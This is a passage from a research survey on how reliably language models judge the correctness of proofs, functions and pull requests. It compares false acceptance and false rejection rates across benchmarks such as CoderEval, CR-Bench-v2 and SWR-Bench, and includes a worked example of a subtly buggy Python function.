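Pseudo-formalization should make missing cases easier to notice. If a solver proves a result only for odd numbers but needs it for all whole numbers, the module's conclusion is broader than its proof supports. The method can fail if the model rewriting the proof adds the missing case, because the critic would then accept an argument the solver never gave. To reduce this risk, Barkallah and colleagues have a model compare the rewritten proof with the original and correct any differences.

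On Hard2Verify, GPT-5.4 mini found about as many wrong steps with pseudo-formalization as without it, but flagged fewer correct ones. The method also improved detection on a harder set of 100 research papers, with 109 errors the papers' authors later corrected. Every paper in that set contains a known error, so the set can't show how often the method would reject a sound paper. Some of its apparent false alarms may be real errors the authors never disclosed.

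As long as the modules stay short, each check needs about the same amount of text regardless of the proof's length. This may explain why the method improved detection more on research papers than on the shorter Olympiad solutions, but the two sets also differ in subject and in the source of their errors.

### Evidence that models judge proofs well

Other results are more favourable to critics. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) cites a large study, *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025). That study found that language models could approach human performance at judging whether a proof was correct, although they could be weaker at judging their own.

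Petrov and colleagues also used gpt-oss-120b to check solutions to high-school competition problems. The model compared the final answer with a key, then judged whether the written solution was complete. On 200 solutions, its verdicts were 93.5% accurate, measured against GPT-5.4's judgments after the researchers settled disagreements by hand. In *AdvancedMathBench*, the same model accepted 61% of the flawed proofs.

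The answer key explains part of this difference, because it removes every solution with a wrong answer before gpt-oss-120b judges the reasoning. The 93.5% figure also measures overall accuracy, not the false acceptance rate. Since the researchers reviewed only disagreements, an error both models missed would count as a correct verdict.

The level of the mathematics probably matters too, but *AdvancedMathBench* provides only limited support for this. On its 31 doctoral-level problems, 10 of the 11 critics correctly explained the fault in a larger share of flawed proofs than on the whole test, though sometimes only slightly. GPT-5.5, however, accepted only 53% of the valid proofs on these problems, compared with 79% overall. Harder mathematics seems to have made GPT-5.5 reject more valid proofs, without making the critics miss more errors.

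How closely a model matches human graders depends on the grading standard. Ospanov and colleagues cite work in which human graders agreed about 90% of the time when they only marked proofs right or wrong, but their own two experts gave identical marks on a 0-to-7 scale only 58% of the time. A model can therefore come close to human performance on right-or-wrong grading and still disagree with experts about partial marks. Even right-or-wrong grading requires graders to agree on which omissions are acceptable. Most of GPT-5.5's false rejections came from being stricter about omissions than the experts were.

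Results also depend on the judging model, as the wide range of error rates in *AdvancedMathBench* shows, and on how researchers choose the proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* left out proofs that were trivial to judge, and Sun deliberately included deceptive ones. A critic that does well on a broad sample of proofs could still accept many deceptive ones. To separate the effects of level, strictness and selection, researchers would need to give the same critics ordinary and deliberately difficult proofs at each level, and have the same experts judge all the proofs by one standard.

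## Judging from its text whether a program is correct

A critic can only read a proof, but it can also run a program if it has a working environment and a test suite. *Aletheia* (2026), a paper on training critics for code, cites the resources these require as a reason to want critics that only read the code.

In the simplest version of this task, the critic sees a requirement in ordinary language and one function, and decides whether the function meets the requirement. Suppose the requirement is to return the length of the longest run of equal neighbouring items in a list:

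```python
def longest_run(items):
    best = 0
    run = 1
    for i in range(1, len(items)):
        if items[i] == items[i - 1]:
            run += 1
        else:
            best = max(best, run)
            run = 1
    return best
```

Here `run` is the length of the current run and `best` is the longest one so far. The function correctly returns 3 for the list 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, but it returns 1 instead of 3 for 1, 2, 2, 2.

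To notice this, a critic has to pick a list whose longest run comes last and follow both variables through the loop. The second item differs from the first, so `best` becomes 1 and `run` goes back to 1. The next two items raise `run` to 3, but the list then ends and the function returns `best`, which is still 1. Each line does what it appears to do, and the fault is a missing comparison after the loop. A critic that checks line by line, or traces only the first list, will therefore probably accept the function.

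### Eight critics on CoderEval

Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, tested eight models as critics on CoderEval, a set of Java and Python problems with descriptions, reference solutions and tests. The critics judged 2,686 functions, most of them written by the same eight models and the rest the human-written reference solutions. They saw each function and its problem description, but no reference solution to compare it with. A function counted as correct if it passed the tests. The models all predate 2025, so the error rates are out of date.

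The table gives results for a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Kappa here measures how far a critic agrees with the tests beyond chance. The last column is a false rejection rate, because all the human-written functions had passed their tests.

| Critic | Kappa, Java | Kappa, Python | Human-written Java functions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 0.03 | −0.04 | 25% |
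| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 0.03 | 0.03 | 24% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 0.15 | 0.05 | 36% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 0.04 | 0.01 | 22% |
| CodeLlama 13B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 42% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 0.10 | 0.03 | 27% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.16 | 0.09 | 72% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.21 | 0.10 | 47% |

GPT-4-turbo, the best of the models tested, accepted 50% of the wrong Java functions and rejected 28% of the correct ones. In Python it accepted 35% of the wrong functions and rejected 54% of the correct ones. It was stricter in Python but even less able to tell correct functions from wrong ones, with a discriminability (d') of about 0.3, compared with about 0.6 in Java.

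It also rejected 47% of the human-written Java functions but only 28% of all correct Java functions, so it must have rejected less than 28% of the correct functions written by models. Crupi and colleagues suggest that human code looks less natural to a language model. Problem difficulty could also explain the gap. Every problem has a human-written solution, while the models presumably passed the tests mostly on easier problems, and Zhou and colleagues found that critics reject correct solutions more often when the problems are hard.

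The researchers then read a sample of mistakes, 15 of each kind for every critic. In 37% of the false acceptances, the critic failed to detect wrong behaviour, such as a missing check for null values that the description asked for. In 32%, it lacked information about other code that the function needed to use. Another 27% came from ambiguous descriptions, which Crupi and colleagues don't regard as the critic's fault. But missing context can't be the main problem, because the critics did no better on functions that don't depend on outside code.

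False rejections had different causes. In 33% of them, the critic flagged statements that weren't in the function, or flagged something as missing when it was there. In 19%, the critic misinterpreted a statement that was in the function.

### Small changes to correct functions

Crupi and colleagues also tested whether critics that accept a correct function understand it. They took 332 correct functions that both GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had accepted and made two new versions of each. A tool inserted a bug into one. The other behaved exactly like the original but was written slightly differently, for instance with a `while` loop instead of a `for` loop. A critic that understood the original should reject the buggy version and accept the other.

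GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo both accepted the original programs and rejected at least 88% of the buggy versions. But GPT-4-turbo also rejected 21% of the equivalent Java versions and 36% of the Python ones, and GPT-3.5-turbo rejected 46% and 54%. Harmless changes therefore often reversed their verdicts.

GPT-4-turbo's detection rate of 97% and false rejection rate of 36% in Python give a d' of about 2.2, compared with 0.3 in the main test. This is some of the clearest evidence that inserted errors are easier to catch than natural ones. But the comparison is biased towards that result, because the inserted errors were all in functions that the critic had already judged correctly.

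### Asking for an explanation and a fix

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) tested five models on pairs of Python programs. Each pair had one correct and one buggy program for the same requirement. The programs came from HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems; MBPP, a larger set of basic tasks; and QuixBugs, a small set of algorithms with known defects. With one prompt, the models had to answer only yes or no. With a second, they also had to explain their answer, and with a third, they had to explain and fix any program they rejected.

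Their "false positive" is a buggy program that the critic accepts, which this report calls a false acceptance. Each cell gives the false acceptance rate, then the false rejection rate.

| Critic | Problems | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | HumanEval | 2% / 26% | 0% / 59% | 0% / 73% |
| GPT-4o | MBPP | 4% / 36% | 0% / 74% | near 0% / 88% |
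| Gemini 2.0 Flash | HumanEval | 9% / 26% | 7% / 23% | 5% / 34% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | MBPP | 10% / 35% | 11% / 35% | 8% / 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | HumanEval | 2% / 26% | 1% / 34% | 1% / 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | MBPP | 7% / 58% | 7% / 56% | 5% / 62% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | HumanEval | 7% / 36% | 15% / 31% | 5% / 49% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | MBPP | 5% / 61% | 7% / 48% | 4% / 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HumanEval | 17% / 57% | 7% / 87% | 6% / 84% |
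| Llama-3.1-8B | MBPP | 4% / 75% | 0% / 92% | 2% / 88% |

Every critic rejected more correct programs and accepted fewer buggy ones when asked for an explanation and a fix than when asked only for a verdict. On HumanEval, the number of buggy programs GPT-4o accepted fell from 4 to 0, but the number of correct programs it rejected rose from 43 to 120. Gemini 2.0 Flash is the clearest example of the shift in strictness, because its d' on HumanEval was about 2.0 with either prompt while its criterion (c) rose from about 0.4 to 0.6.

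Asking for an explanation alone had less consistent effects, and it made Mistral Small more lenient. In both longer prompts, the critic had to give its verdict before the explanation, so the explanation couldn't improve the verdict. The experiment therefore measures how verdicts change when the prompt also asks for an explanation or repair, and it provides little evidence about critics that reason before giving a verdict.

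False acceptances were more common on QuixBugs. With the verdict-only prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 22.5% of its buggy programs and Mistral Small accepted 40%, although both figures come from a small number of programs. Elsewhere the rates were far below those on CoderEval, probably in part because most of the bugs were inserted into correct solutions instead of arising naturally.

Jin and Chen classified 4,190 explanations that critics gave for rejecting correct programs. In 48% of them, the critic claimed that the logic was wrong, often without giving an input that would make the program fail. In another 14%, the critic cited a requirement that the task didn't contain, in 13% it reported a boundary error that wasn't there, and in 12% it misread the task. Critics rarely complained about style or speed. Jin and Chen propose requiring a concrete counterexample. For the function above,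 that would be the list 1, 2, 2, 2, with 3 as the correct output, and a user could run the function on that list to see whether it returns 3.

Critics that correctly rejected a buggy program often misidentified the kind of bug. Their explanations described the symptom correctly in at least 91% of cases for every model and set of problems, but identified the kind of bug in only 38% to 75%. GPT-4o judged whether the explanations were correct, so its mistakes affect these figures.

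### When the tests are too weak or too strict

Labels on programs usually come from tests, which can miss errors just as human graders of proofs can. The `longest_run` function passes any test suite in which the longest run never comes last, so a critic that rejected it for the right reason would seem to have rejected a correct program.

Crupi and colleagues found 27 CoderEval problems whose tests accepted a function with an empty body or one that only returned a fixed value. In another 59, the reference solution failed its own tests. They removed all 86 problems before testing the critics, but these checks can't detect a test suite that misses a single boundary case.

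*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) measured the problem on HumanEval by generating many more test inputs, some with a language model and some by mutating existing inputs. The extended version, HumanEval+, has about 80 times as many tests, and *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports roughly 764 added tests per problem. The extra tests exposed many wrong programs that had passed the original ones. They lowered pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes, by up to 19.3–28.9%, according to Gupta and Joshi, who cite the 2023 paper.

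More tests don't make the labels perfect. Gupta and Joshi also cite a study in which MBPP's original tests accepted 15.3% of a model's programs that extended tests rejected. The study's researchers inspected such cases and found that only about half of the programs were wrong.

Jin and Chen took their labels from the reference solutions, which can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions are wrong, or about 18 of the 164. GPT-4o rejected 43 of the supposedly correct programs when it gave only a verdict. Even if those 43 included all 18 wrong ones, it would still have rejected 25 of the remaining 146, or 17%. Wrong reference solutions could therefore explain at most about 18 of the 43 rejections, or 42%.

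Tests can also fail a correct program. MBPP's descriptions leave out the function name that the tests expect, so a program that uses another name fails. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026), a small Qwen model made 128 attempts at each MBPP problem. It passed the tests at least once on 12% of the problems with the original descriptions, and on 79% when the descriptions included the name. A critic that accepts a program that fails only because of its function name appears to have made a false acceptance.

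### Programs that cannot run

A program that Python can't parse is certainly wrong, regardless of what the tests cover. Fetanat found many such programs in the output of two trained models. Most had an extra closing bracket, as in `for i in range(1, len(numbers))):`. The critic was Qwen2.5-72B, a 2024 model that answered with a single character. It accepted about 60% of the unparseable programs even though it could see a reference solution.

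Fetanat then added one extra bracket to programs from an undamaged model. Acceptance fell only from 84.1% to 60.2%. The critic may have assessed the intended algorithm and missed the bracket, or detected it but treated it as too minor to matter. Either way, its approval didn't show that the program would run, whereas Python's parser can detect the extra bracket almost instantly.

### Newer critics on natural and invented code

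Several 2026 measurements use newer critics. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) includes a test on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The wrong programs in this test contain a small model's own mistakes, and hidden tests determine which programs are labeled correct. The false rejection rates and d' below are calculated from the published figures.

| Critic | False acceptance | False rejection | d' |
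|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 26% | 5% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B (also the solver) | 45% | 12% | 1.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 60% | 13% | 0.9 |

These critics lean towards accepting programs, unlike most of those that Jin and Chen tested. The two studies used different prompts and different bugs. The prompt alone can make a large difference. With a strict prompt, Llama-3.1-8B accepted none of the wrong LiveCodeBench programs but only 10% of the correct ones. With a more balanced prompt, it accepted 92% of the wrong programs and 97% of the correct ones.

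Stronger models still have trouble with facts that the program's text doesn't contain. In *Delulu* (2026), GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2-Codex and GLM-4.7 judged two ways of filling a gap in a program, one genuine and one containing something a language model had made up. A critic succeeded if it accepted the first and rejected the second. When the invented part was an import, a line that loads an outside package or module, every critic succeeded in fewer than 56% of cases. Reasoning about the logic doesn't help much here because the answer depends on which packages exist, but running the line would usually show whether the import is real.

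Those scores may be too low, because nobody had yet run the code to check that the supposedly invented completions were really wrong.

### Reading compared with running

Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Solver to System*, had the same critics judge programs before and after running them. The 256 programs, all variants of 32 originals, simulate physical processes such as heat flow and waves. Half were valid, and half had small inserted defects, such as a flipped sign, that still let them run. Each critic first gave a verdict from the text alone, then could take up to six actions, such as changing the simulation or analyzing its output, before revising that verdict.

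Gemini 3.7 Flash with extended reasoning correctly judged whether a program was correct 93% of the time from reading alone, and running the programs added 1.9 percentage points. For Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning, running them added 9.3 points. The stronger critic had little room to improve, partly because the programs were short and textbook-style, with inserted defects. Its 93% accuracy is weak evidence of how well it would judge longer programs or a solver's own mistakes.

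A critic that can run a program still has to know what the program should do. When Berman and colleagues replaced the programs' comments with ones from a program for a different kind of equation, Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning accepted only 25% of the valid programs, even after running them. For 31% of the invalid programs it rejected with extended reasoning, the same model identified none of the defects that caused the failure. For example, it would detect the numerical effects of a flipped sign but attribute them to another part of the code. Gemini 3.7 Flash found at least one real defect in every program it correctly rejected, according to another language model that graded its explanations.

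Jin and Chen ran programs to correct false rejections. When a critic rejected a program and proposed a fix, their filter ran both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. If the original passed, the filter usually overturned the rejection. Averaged over the five critics, the false rejection rate fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP, and no critic's false acceptance rate rose by more than 2.5 points. But the benchmark's tests come close to being an answer key. A user without good tests would have to rely on the ones GPT-4o wrote, and the experiment doesn't show how well the filter works with those alone.

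Another approach is to make the critic trace the program in writing. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) has a model fill in a template with its premises, a trace of each test and a conclusion. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) trains models on written accounts of real program runs, then has them choose among their own solutions by predicting what each would output. Choosing this way worked only slightly worse than running the solutions. But a trace covers only the inputs that someone chooses, so a model could trace `longest_run` perfectly on 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 and accept it without finding the bug.

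## Reviewing changes to real software

Developers seldom judge one function by itself. A programmer who wants to change a shared project usually opens a pull request, which shows the lines added and removed (the diff) with a title and a description. A reviewer reads it and comments on particular lines. The author then revises the change or merges it into the project.

A fault in a pull request may depend on code or behaviour that the diff doesn't show. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha et al., 2026) gives an example from Django, a Python web framework. Part of Django's code searched a database table for an index to delete, but the search also matched uniqueness constraints. If the same columns had both, the search returned two results and the program crashed. GPT-5.2, acting as the reviewer, commented instead that the change might not run on versions of Python older than 2.7, and a human annotator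 labelled that comment as noise.

The reviewer has no list of suspected faults, so it has to decide what to look for and which remarks are worth making. This probably makes the task harder, since Nie and colleagues found that a critic judged a specific proposed error much more reliably than a whole proof.

### Silence as acceptance

A reviewer that makes no remark about a fault has in effect accepted it. Two figures describe how well a reviewer does:

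share of faults reported = real faults that a remark identifies ÷ all real faults

share of remarks that are valid = valid remarks ÷ all remarks

Recall is the share of real faults that a reviewer identifies, and precision is the share of its remarks that identify a real fault. One minus recall is the false acceptance rate for faults. A remark counts only if it identifies the fault, because the author of the change will fix what the remark describes. If a reviewer objects to the wrong line, the author may change that line and merge the real fault.

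The second figure is less closely tied to the false rejection rate. Suppose 20 of 100 changes contain one fault each. A reviewer reports 10 of the faults and makes one unfounded remark on each of 30 sound changes. Its false acceptance rate is 50%, its false rejection rate for changes is 30/80, or 37.5%, and 25% of its remarks are valid. The share of valid remarks, like the precision of accepted solutions, depends on how common faults are. It would be 67% if 60 of the 100 changes were faulty and both error rates stayed the same.

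Neither figure measures how serious the missed faults are. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) therefore adds a score in which a critical finding counts four times as much as a medium one.

### OpenAI's comparison with human reviewers

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) compared human reviewers with ChatGPT and with CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that OpenAI trained by rewarding critiques that contractors rated highly. The models are long out of date, but the study examined missed bugs and false alarms together.

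The reviewers read code that ChatGPT had written for users, mostly short pieces of Python. A critique could contain several comments, each attached to a quoted passage. In one example, a function had to refuse access to files outside the folder `/safedir`, but it only checked whether the path began with `/safedir`. CriticGPT flagged that a folder with a similar name, such as `/safedir-old`, would pass the check. It also flagged that the function opened files only for reading, although the user hadn't asked for anything else.

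The researchers used two sets of bugs. For the first, contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one. OpenAI also asked them to confirm that a critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts, but didn't strictly enforce this. The second set had naturally occurring errors that a human rater had already noticed. These were less severe and easier for people to spot.

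Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, wrote critiques of the same code. They could run it and look things up, and they took about 50 minutes per example. Raters then compared four critiques at a time without knowing who had written them. The raters judged whether each critique reported the known bug, missed any severe problem, invented a problem or raised a nitpick (a trivial complaint).

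Both models caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers. On natural errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues say the human reviewers caught fewer bugs mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and also because they didn't know some libraries well and some bugs were difficult. The inserted bugs probably put the models at a disadvantage, since contractors looked for bugs that a critic could miss. The natural errors favoured people, because a person had already found each one.

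The models also invented bugs and raised nitpicks much more often than people did, though CriticGPT did so less than ChatGPT. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, they often deleted some comments. The edited critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's, but more than critiques by people working alone.

### Trading missed bugs for false alarms

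Critiques with more claims were more likely to include the known bug, and also more likely to include an invented one. McAleese and colleagues built a search procedure that let them choose a point on this trade-off without retraining the critic:

1. The critic has to start a comment by quoting a passage, and it writes four possible continuations.
2. A second model, trained to predict the contractors' ratings, scores the continuations, and the search keeps the best two.
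3. The search extends these with another quoted passage, for four rounds in all. This produces 28 candidate critiques.
4. The search chooses the candidate with the highest total of its predicted rating and a bonus for each quoted passage.

A larger bonus favours longer critiques. At the four settings tested, CriticGPT quoted an average of two, three, four and five passages. As the number rose, it caught more problems but also raised more false alarms. The bonus works much like the threshold of a process reward model. The researchers could not say which setting would be best for training ChatGPT, because finding out would have required a separate training run for each one.

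"LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" also tested CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples that a first rater had called flawless, most of which were not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique and found a problem that substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Contractors who reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique found such problems in 6% of cases. The critic seems to have helped people find errors that the first rater had missed. But most of its critiques didn't lead to a much lower rating, and some contractors may have lowered their ratings simply because the critique was persuasive.

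Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a programming contest problem was correct, without running either. Giving them a critique of each solution did not help significantly. The researchers had needed many attempts to get a correct solution to these problems, but the critic had only one attempt at each critique.

The study gives no false rejection rate, because its main tests used only faulty code. Its programs were also short and came without a surrounding codebase.

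### From beginners' errors to OpenSSL

*Can LLMs Find Bugs in Code?* (Mhatre, Nader and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models detect bugs as the bugs depend more on outside knowledge. The researchers gave ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick about 25 faulty pieces of C++ and Python, ranging from beginners' exercises to bugs from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and the data libraries NumPy and Pandas. They graded each answer on a five-level scale from no detection to complete detection.

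The models found nearly all the beginners' errors, such as freeing the same memory twice or changing a copy of a variable instead of the original. They usually recognized the basic fault in the security examples too, but sometimes missed what it would allow an attacker to do. Only Claude fully recognized that a program for unpacking archives could fill the disk if someone gave it a zip bomb, a small archive that expands to an enormous size.

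The models did worse on the OpenSSL bugs. One bug was in a check that compared a number with the largest value an integer type can hold. The program converted that limit to floating point, which can't represent every integer that large, so the conversion rounded it. ChatGPT and Claude noticed the loss of precision, but Llama did not. The comparison itself looks correct, so a reviewer has to know how the machine stores both kinds of number to see the bug.

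Dependence on context doesn't explain every miss. None of the three models found the fault in a self-contained program meant to fill a grid in a spiral, but all of them found a Pandas bug in which a function returned a list instead of a set. Following the spiral requires many steps of reasoning, while the wrong return type is visible in one place.

Mhatre and colleagues asked the models directly whether the code contained errors. If a model missed an advanced bug, the researchers could name the function or show the model a test that exposed the bug. An unprompted reviewer gets no such help, so the study probably overstates how well the models would find these bugs in ordinary review. Every example was faulty, so this study gives no false rejection rate either.

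### Pull requests with known faults

To measure false acceptances in real code review, researchers look for pull requests that introduced a bug. Pereira and colleagues started from bugs that developers had later fixed in open-source Python projects. They traced the corrected lines back to the pull request that had last changed them, and used Claude Opus 4.5 to exclude bugs that a careful reviewer could not have prevented. This left 174 pull requests, each with one known bug.

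Each of four models reviewed the diff once and was then told to look for missed bugs and revise the review. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google, was also tested. Three other models judged whether each remark identified the known fault, made another useful suggestion or was noise. The table shows the revised reviews' results for known faults, averaged across the three judges.

| Reviewer | Known faults reported | Useful remarks, GPT-5.4 as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | DeepSeek V4 Flash as judge |
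|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 33.7% | 97.5% | 78.5% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.0% | 99.4% | 89.5% | 80.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 21.6% | 92.0% | 75.2% | 38.7% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 13.4% | 86.8% | 63.0% | 33.7% |
| Gemini Code Assist | 8.1% | 98.1% | 77.7% | 58.1% |

The best reviewers missed about two thirds of the known faults. GPT-5.2 made roughly 1,600 remarks, or nine per pull request, but identified only about 57 of the 174 faults. It did better on severe faults, reporting 46% of them compared with 27% of medium-severity faults. Gemini Code Assist missed 92% of the known faults, even though the judges considered 78% of its remarks useful on average.

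Newer models have done much better on another benchmark. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half before the faulty change was merged, and developers had discovered the rest afterwards. Each AI reviewer could explore the whole project and run code. It was not told that the change contained a bug, and it had to rank its remarks by severity.

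In its five highest-ranked remarks, Claude Opus 5 reported 71.9% of the bugs, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 about five months earlier. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those discovered later. The 64.2% figure is the better comparison with *CR-Bench-v2*, because all the bugs in that benchmark had escaped review. Newer models and access to the whole project may both have contributed to the difference between the two benchmarks' results, but the benchmarks also chose their bugs differently.

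Some of the remaining misses may be labelling mistakes. When Yang and colleagues checked 40 of their bugs by hand, they found that three were not real defects or could not be detected from the available information. On that sample, even a perfect reviewer would score about 92%.

Scores fell by up to 25.5% on 800 further tasks from two private codebases at one large company. Many more of the bugs there depended on parts of the project outside the diff. The models also can't have seen this code in training, whereas they may have memorized the later fixes to some open-source bugs. The open-source results therefore probably overstate how well the models would do on a company's private code.

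*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) turns human reviewers' remarks into tests that fail until the problem is fixed, so no model has to decide whether a remark matches a known fault. An AI reviewer writes its remarks, a coding agent revises the program in response, and the tests show whether the problem is gone. By this measure, systems including Claude Code, Codex and Devin Review identified about 40% of the problems. The result also depends on the coding agent, which could fail to act on a correct remark or fix something the reviewer never mentioned.

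### How many remarks are wrong

Yang and colleagues measured only whether a reviewer found the known bug, so adding four false alarms to every correct remark would not lower a reviewer's score. To address this, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2025) included correct code in *SWR-Bench*. They used 500 pull requests in which human reviewers had asked for substantial changes and 500 in which they had not. They also removed pull requests whose faults had come to light later. The pull requests in the two groups had similar numbers of changed lines, so a reviewer couldn't use size to tell them apart.

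The table shows some results for models from 2025. The tools use different prompts and procedures, and a remark counts as valid only if it matches a change that a human reviewer requested.

| Tool and model | Requested changes reported | Valid remarks | Remarks per pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR-Review, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 16.7% | 1.3 |
| PR-Review, DeepSeek-R1 | 25.5% | 14.6% | 1.7 |
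| Hybrid-Review, DeepSeek-R1 | 28.4% | 3.3% | 8.0 |
| LLM-Review, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14.3% | 9.9% | 1.4 |
| SWR-Agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.7% | 8.3% | 2.6 |

Over the 1,000 pull requests, PR-Review with Gemini 2.5 Pro reported about 220 of the 950 requested changes and made about 1,100 remarks that matched none of them. With DeepSeek-R1, Hybrid-Review made nearly five times as many remarks as PR-Review but reported only three percentage points more of the requested changes.

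About two thirds of the requested changes concerned matters such as structure and maintainability. PR-Review with Gemini 2.5 Pro reported 41% of the requested changes to what the program does, which implies a false acceptance rate of 59% for these faults. The benchmark probably understates the share of valid remarks, because it counts a remark as wrong even if it describes a real problem that the human reviewers overlooked.

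*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) instead uses a judge model to label each remark "confirmed" if it matches a human reviewer's, "plausible" if it is accurate but matches none, and "fabricated" if it makes a false claim or refers to code the reviewing model was not shown. On 100 pull requests, eight models reported 21% to 31% of the problems that human reviewers had raised, and 19% to 42% of their remarks were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported 30% of the problems, and 23% of its remarks were fabricated. GPT-4o had the lowest share of fabricated remarks, 19%, but reported only 22% of the problems.

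The share of wrong remarks depends heavily on the definition. It was over 80% for the best tool in *SWR-Bench*, where a remark counted as correct only if it matched a human request, and about 10% for GPT-5.2 in *CR-Bench-v2*, where any constructive suggestion counts as useful. Even with one definition, judgments vary. GPT-5.4 called 99% of GPT-5.2's first-draft remarks useful under one set of instructions and 35% under another, though the share of known faults it judged the same reviews to have found varied only between 24% and 31%. Human developers also disagree. When three of them labelled 60 remarks, each pair agreed on only 48% to 75% of them.

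The share of known faults reported is therefore the more reliable of the two figures. There is no equally reliable estimate of how often AI reviewers object to sound changes.

### Whether more context helps

The evidence is mixed on whether reviewers do better when they can see code outside the diff, which many faults may depend on. In *SWR-Bench*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported 14% of the requested changes when it saw only the diff and 23% when it could explore the project. When exploring, though, it also made nearly twice as many remarks, and a smaller share of them were valid. Gemini 2.5 Pro made fewer remarks when it could explore, and the share of requested changes it reported fell from 21% to 19%. Access to the project seems to have affected how many remarks these models made more than how well they recognized problems.

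Kumar found that all eight models scored lower when the prompt added related code and test outlines to the diff. He concludes that models have trouble focusing on the changed lines. But the prompts grew only from about 2,000 to 2,500 tokens, so they contained a small, preselected sample of the project. The score also combines several measures, including penalties for fabricated and redundant remarks, so a lower score doesn't show that the models found fewer problems.

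Newer agents can choose what to read. Yang and colleagues found that instructions encouraging agents to explore more improved bug detection by up to 5.8%, at about 10% more cost. The agents spent most of their turns reading and searching, and Claude Opus 5 ran code in only 9.7% of its turns. They still missed a larger share of bugs when finding them required reasoning about distant parts of the project, or when the changes were large or varied. In some cases they accepted a misleading description or code comment, much as the multimodal critics accepted plausible explanations for wrong answers. To test the effect of context directly, the same recent model could review the same changes with and without access to the project.

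### AI review of AI-written code

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) compared AI-written and human-written pull requests in the same GitHub projects. Most of the AI-written pull requests received no review. Reviews of the rest came mostly from AI agents, and people often took part by giving an agent instructions instead of writing their own assessment. Human-written pull requests were more likely to be reviewed only by people.

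A missing review on GitHub doesn't prove that nobody read the code, because a developer may check an agent's work before the agent opens the pull request. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) similarly note that their data leave out human reviews, so a person may also have looked at changes they classify as closed-loop AI review, in which one AI agent contributes code and another reviews it.

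Even when people take part, an AI review may not help them catch the most serious faults. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI-written reviews increased the number of minor problems that expert developers found, but not the number of severe ones. The reviews drew the developers' attention to different parts of the code, and did not save them time or make them more confident. Yang and colleagues also cite a study of 4,335 pull requests in industry, where developers acted on many of the automated comments but complained that others were wrong, unnecessary or irrelevant. Pull requests also took longer to close on average.

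None of this field evidence gives a false acceptance rate for AI reviewers of AI-written code. The benchmarks can't either, because they draw on project histories that go back years and probably consist mostly of human-written changes. Zhou and colleagues found that critics miss more errors by stronger solvers, so the rate could be higher for code written by a capable agent. Project maintainers could measure it by tracing later bug fixes back to AI-written pull requests and counting how many of those bugs the AI reviewer had reported.

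## Whether stronger critics or additional critics close the gap

A user whose critic accepts too much wrong work can switch to a stronger model, score its judgments more finely or add a second critic. Each of these changes can improve overall results without reducing the number of errors accepted. A larger model, for example, may be more accurate only because it rejects correct work less often.

### What a critic adds to a solver

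*When Does Verification Pay Off?* measures critics by how much they improve a solver's results. Suppose a solver keeps writing solutions to a problem until the critic accepts one. With unlimited attempts, the paper expects the share of final solutions that are correct to approach the critic's precision. It defines verifier gain as the improvement over using the solver alone:

verifier gain = share of accepted solutions that are correct − share of all solutions that are correct

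In tests of 144 pairs of solvers and critics, the predicted gains matched the actual ones better when solvers had ten attempts at each problem than when they had three.

Verifier gain also depends on how often the solver is wrong. If a critic accepts 20% of wrong solutions and rejects 20% of correct ones, the gain is about 26 points when the solver is right 60% of the time, but only about 7 points when the solver is right 90% of the time.

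### Larger and further-trained critics

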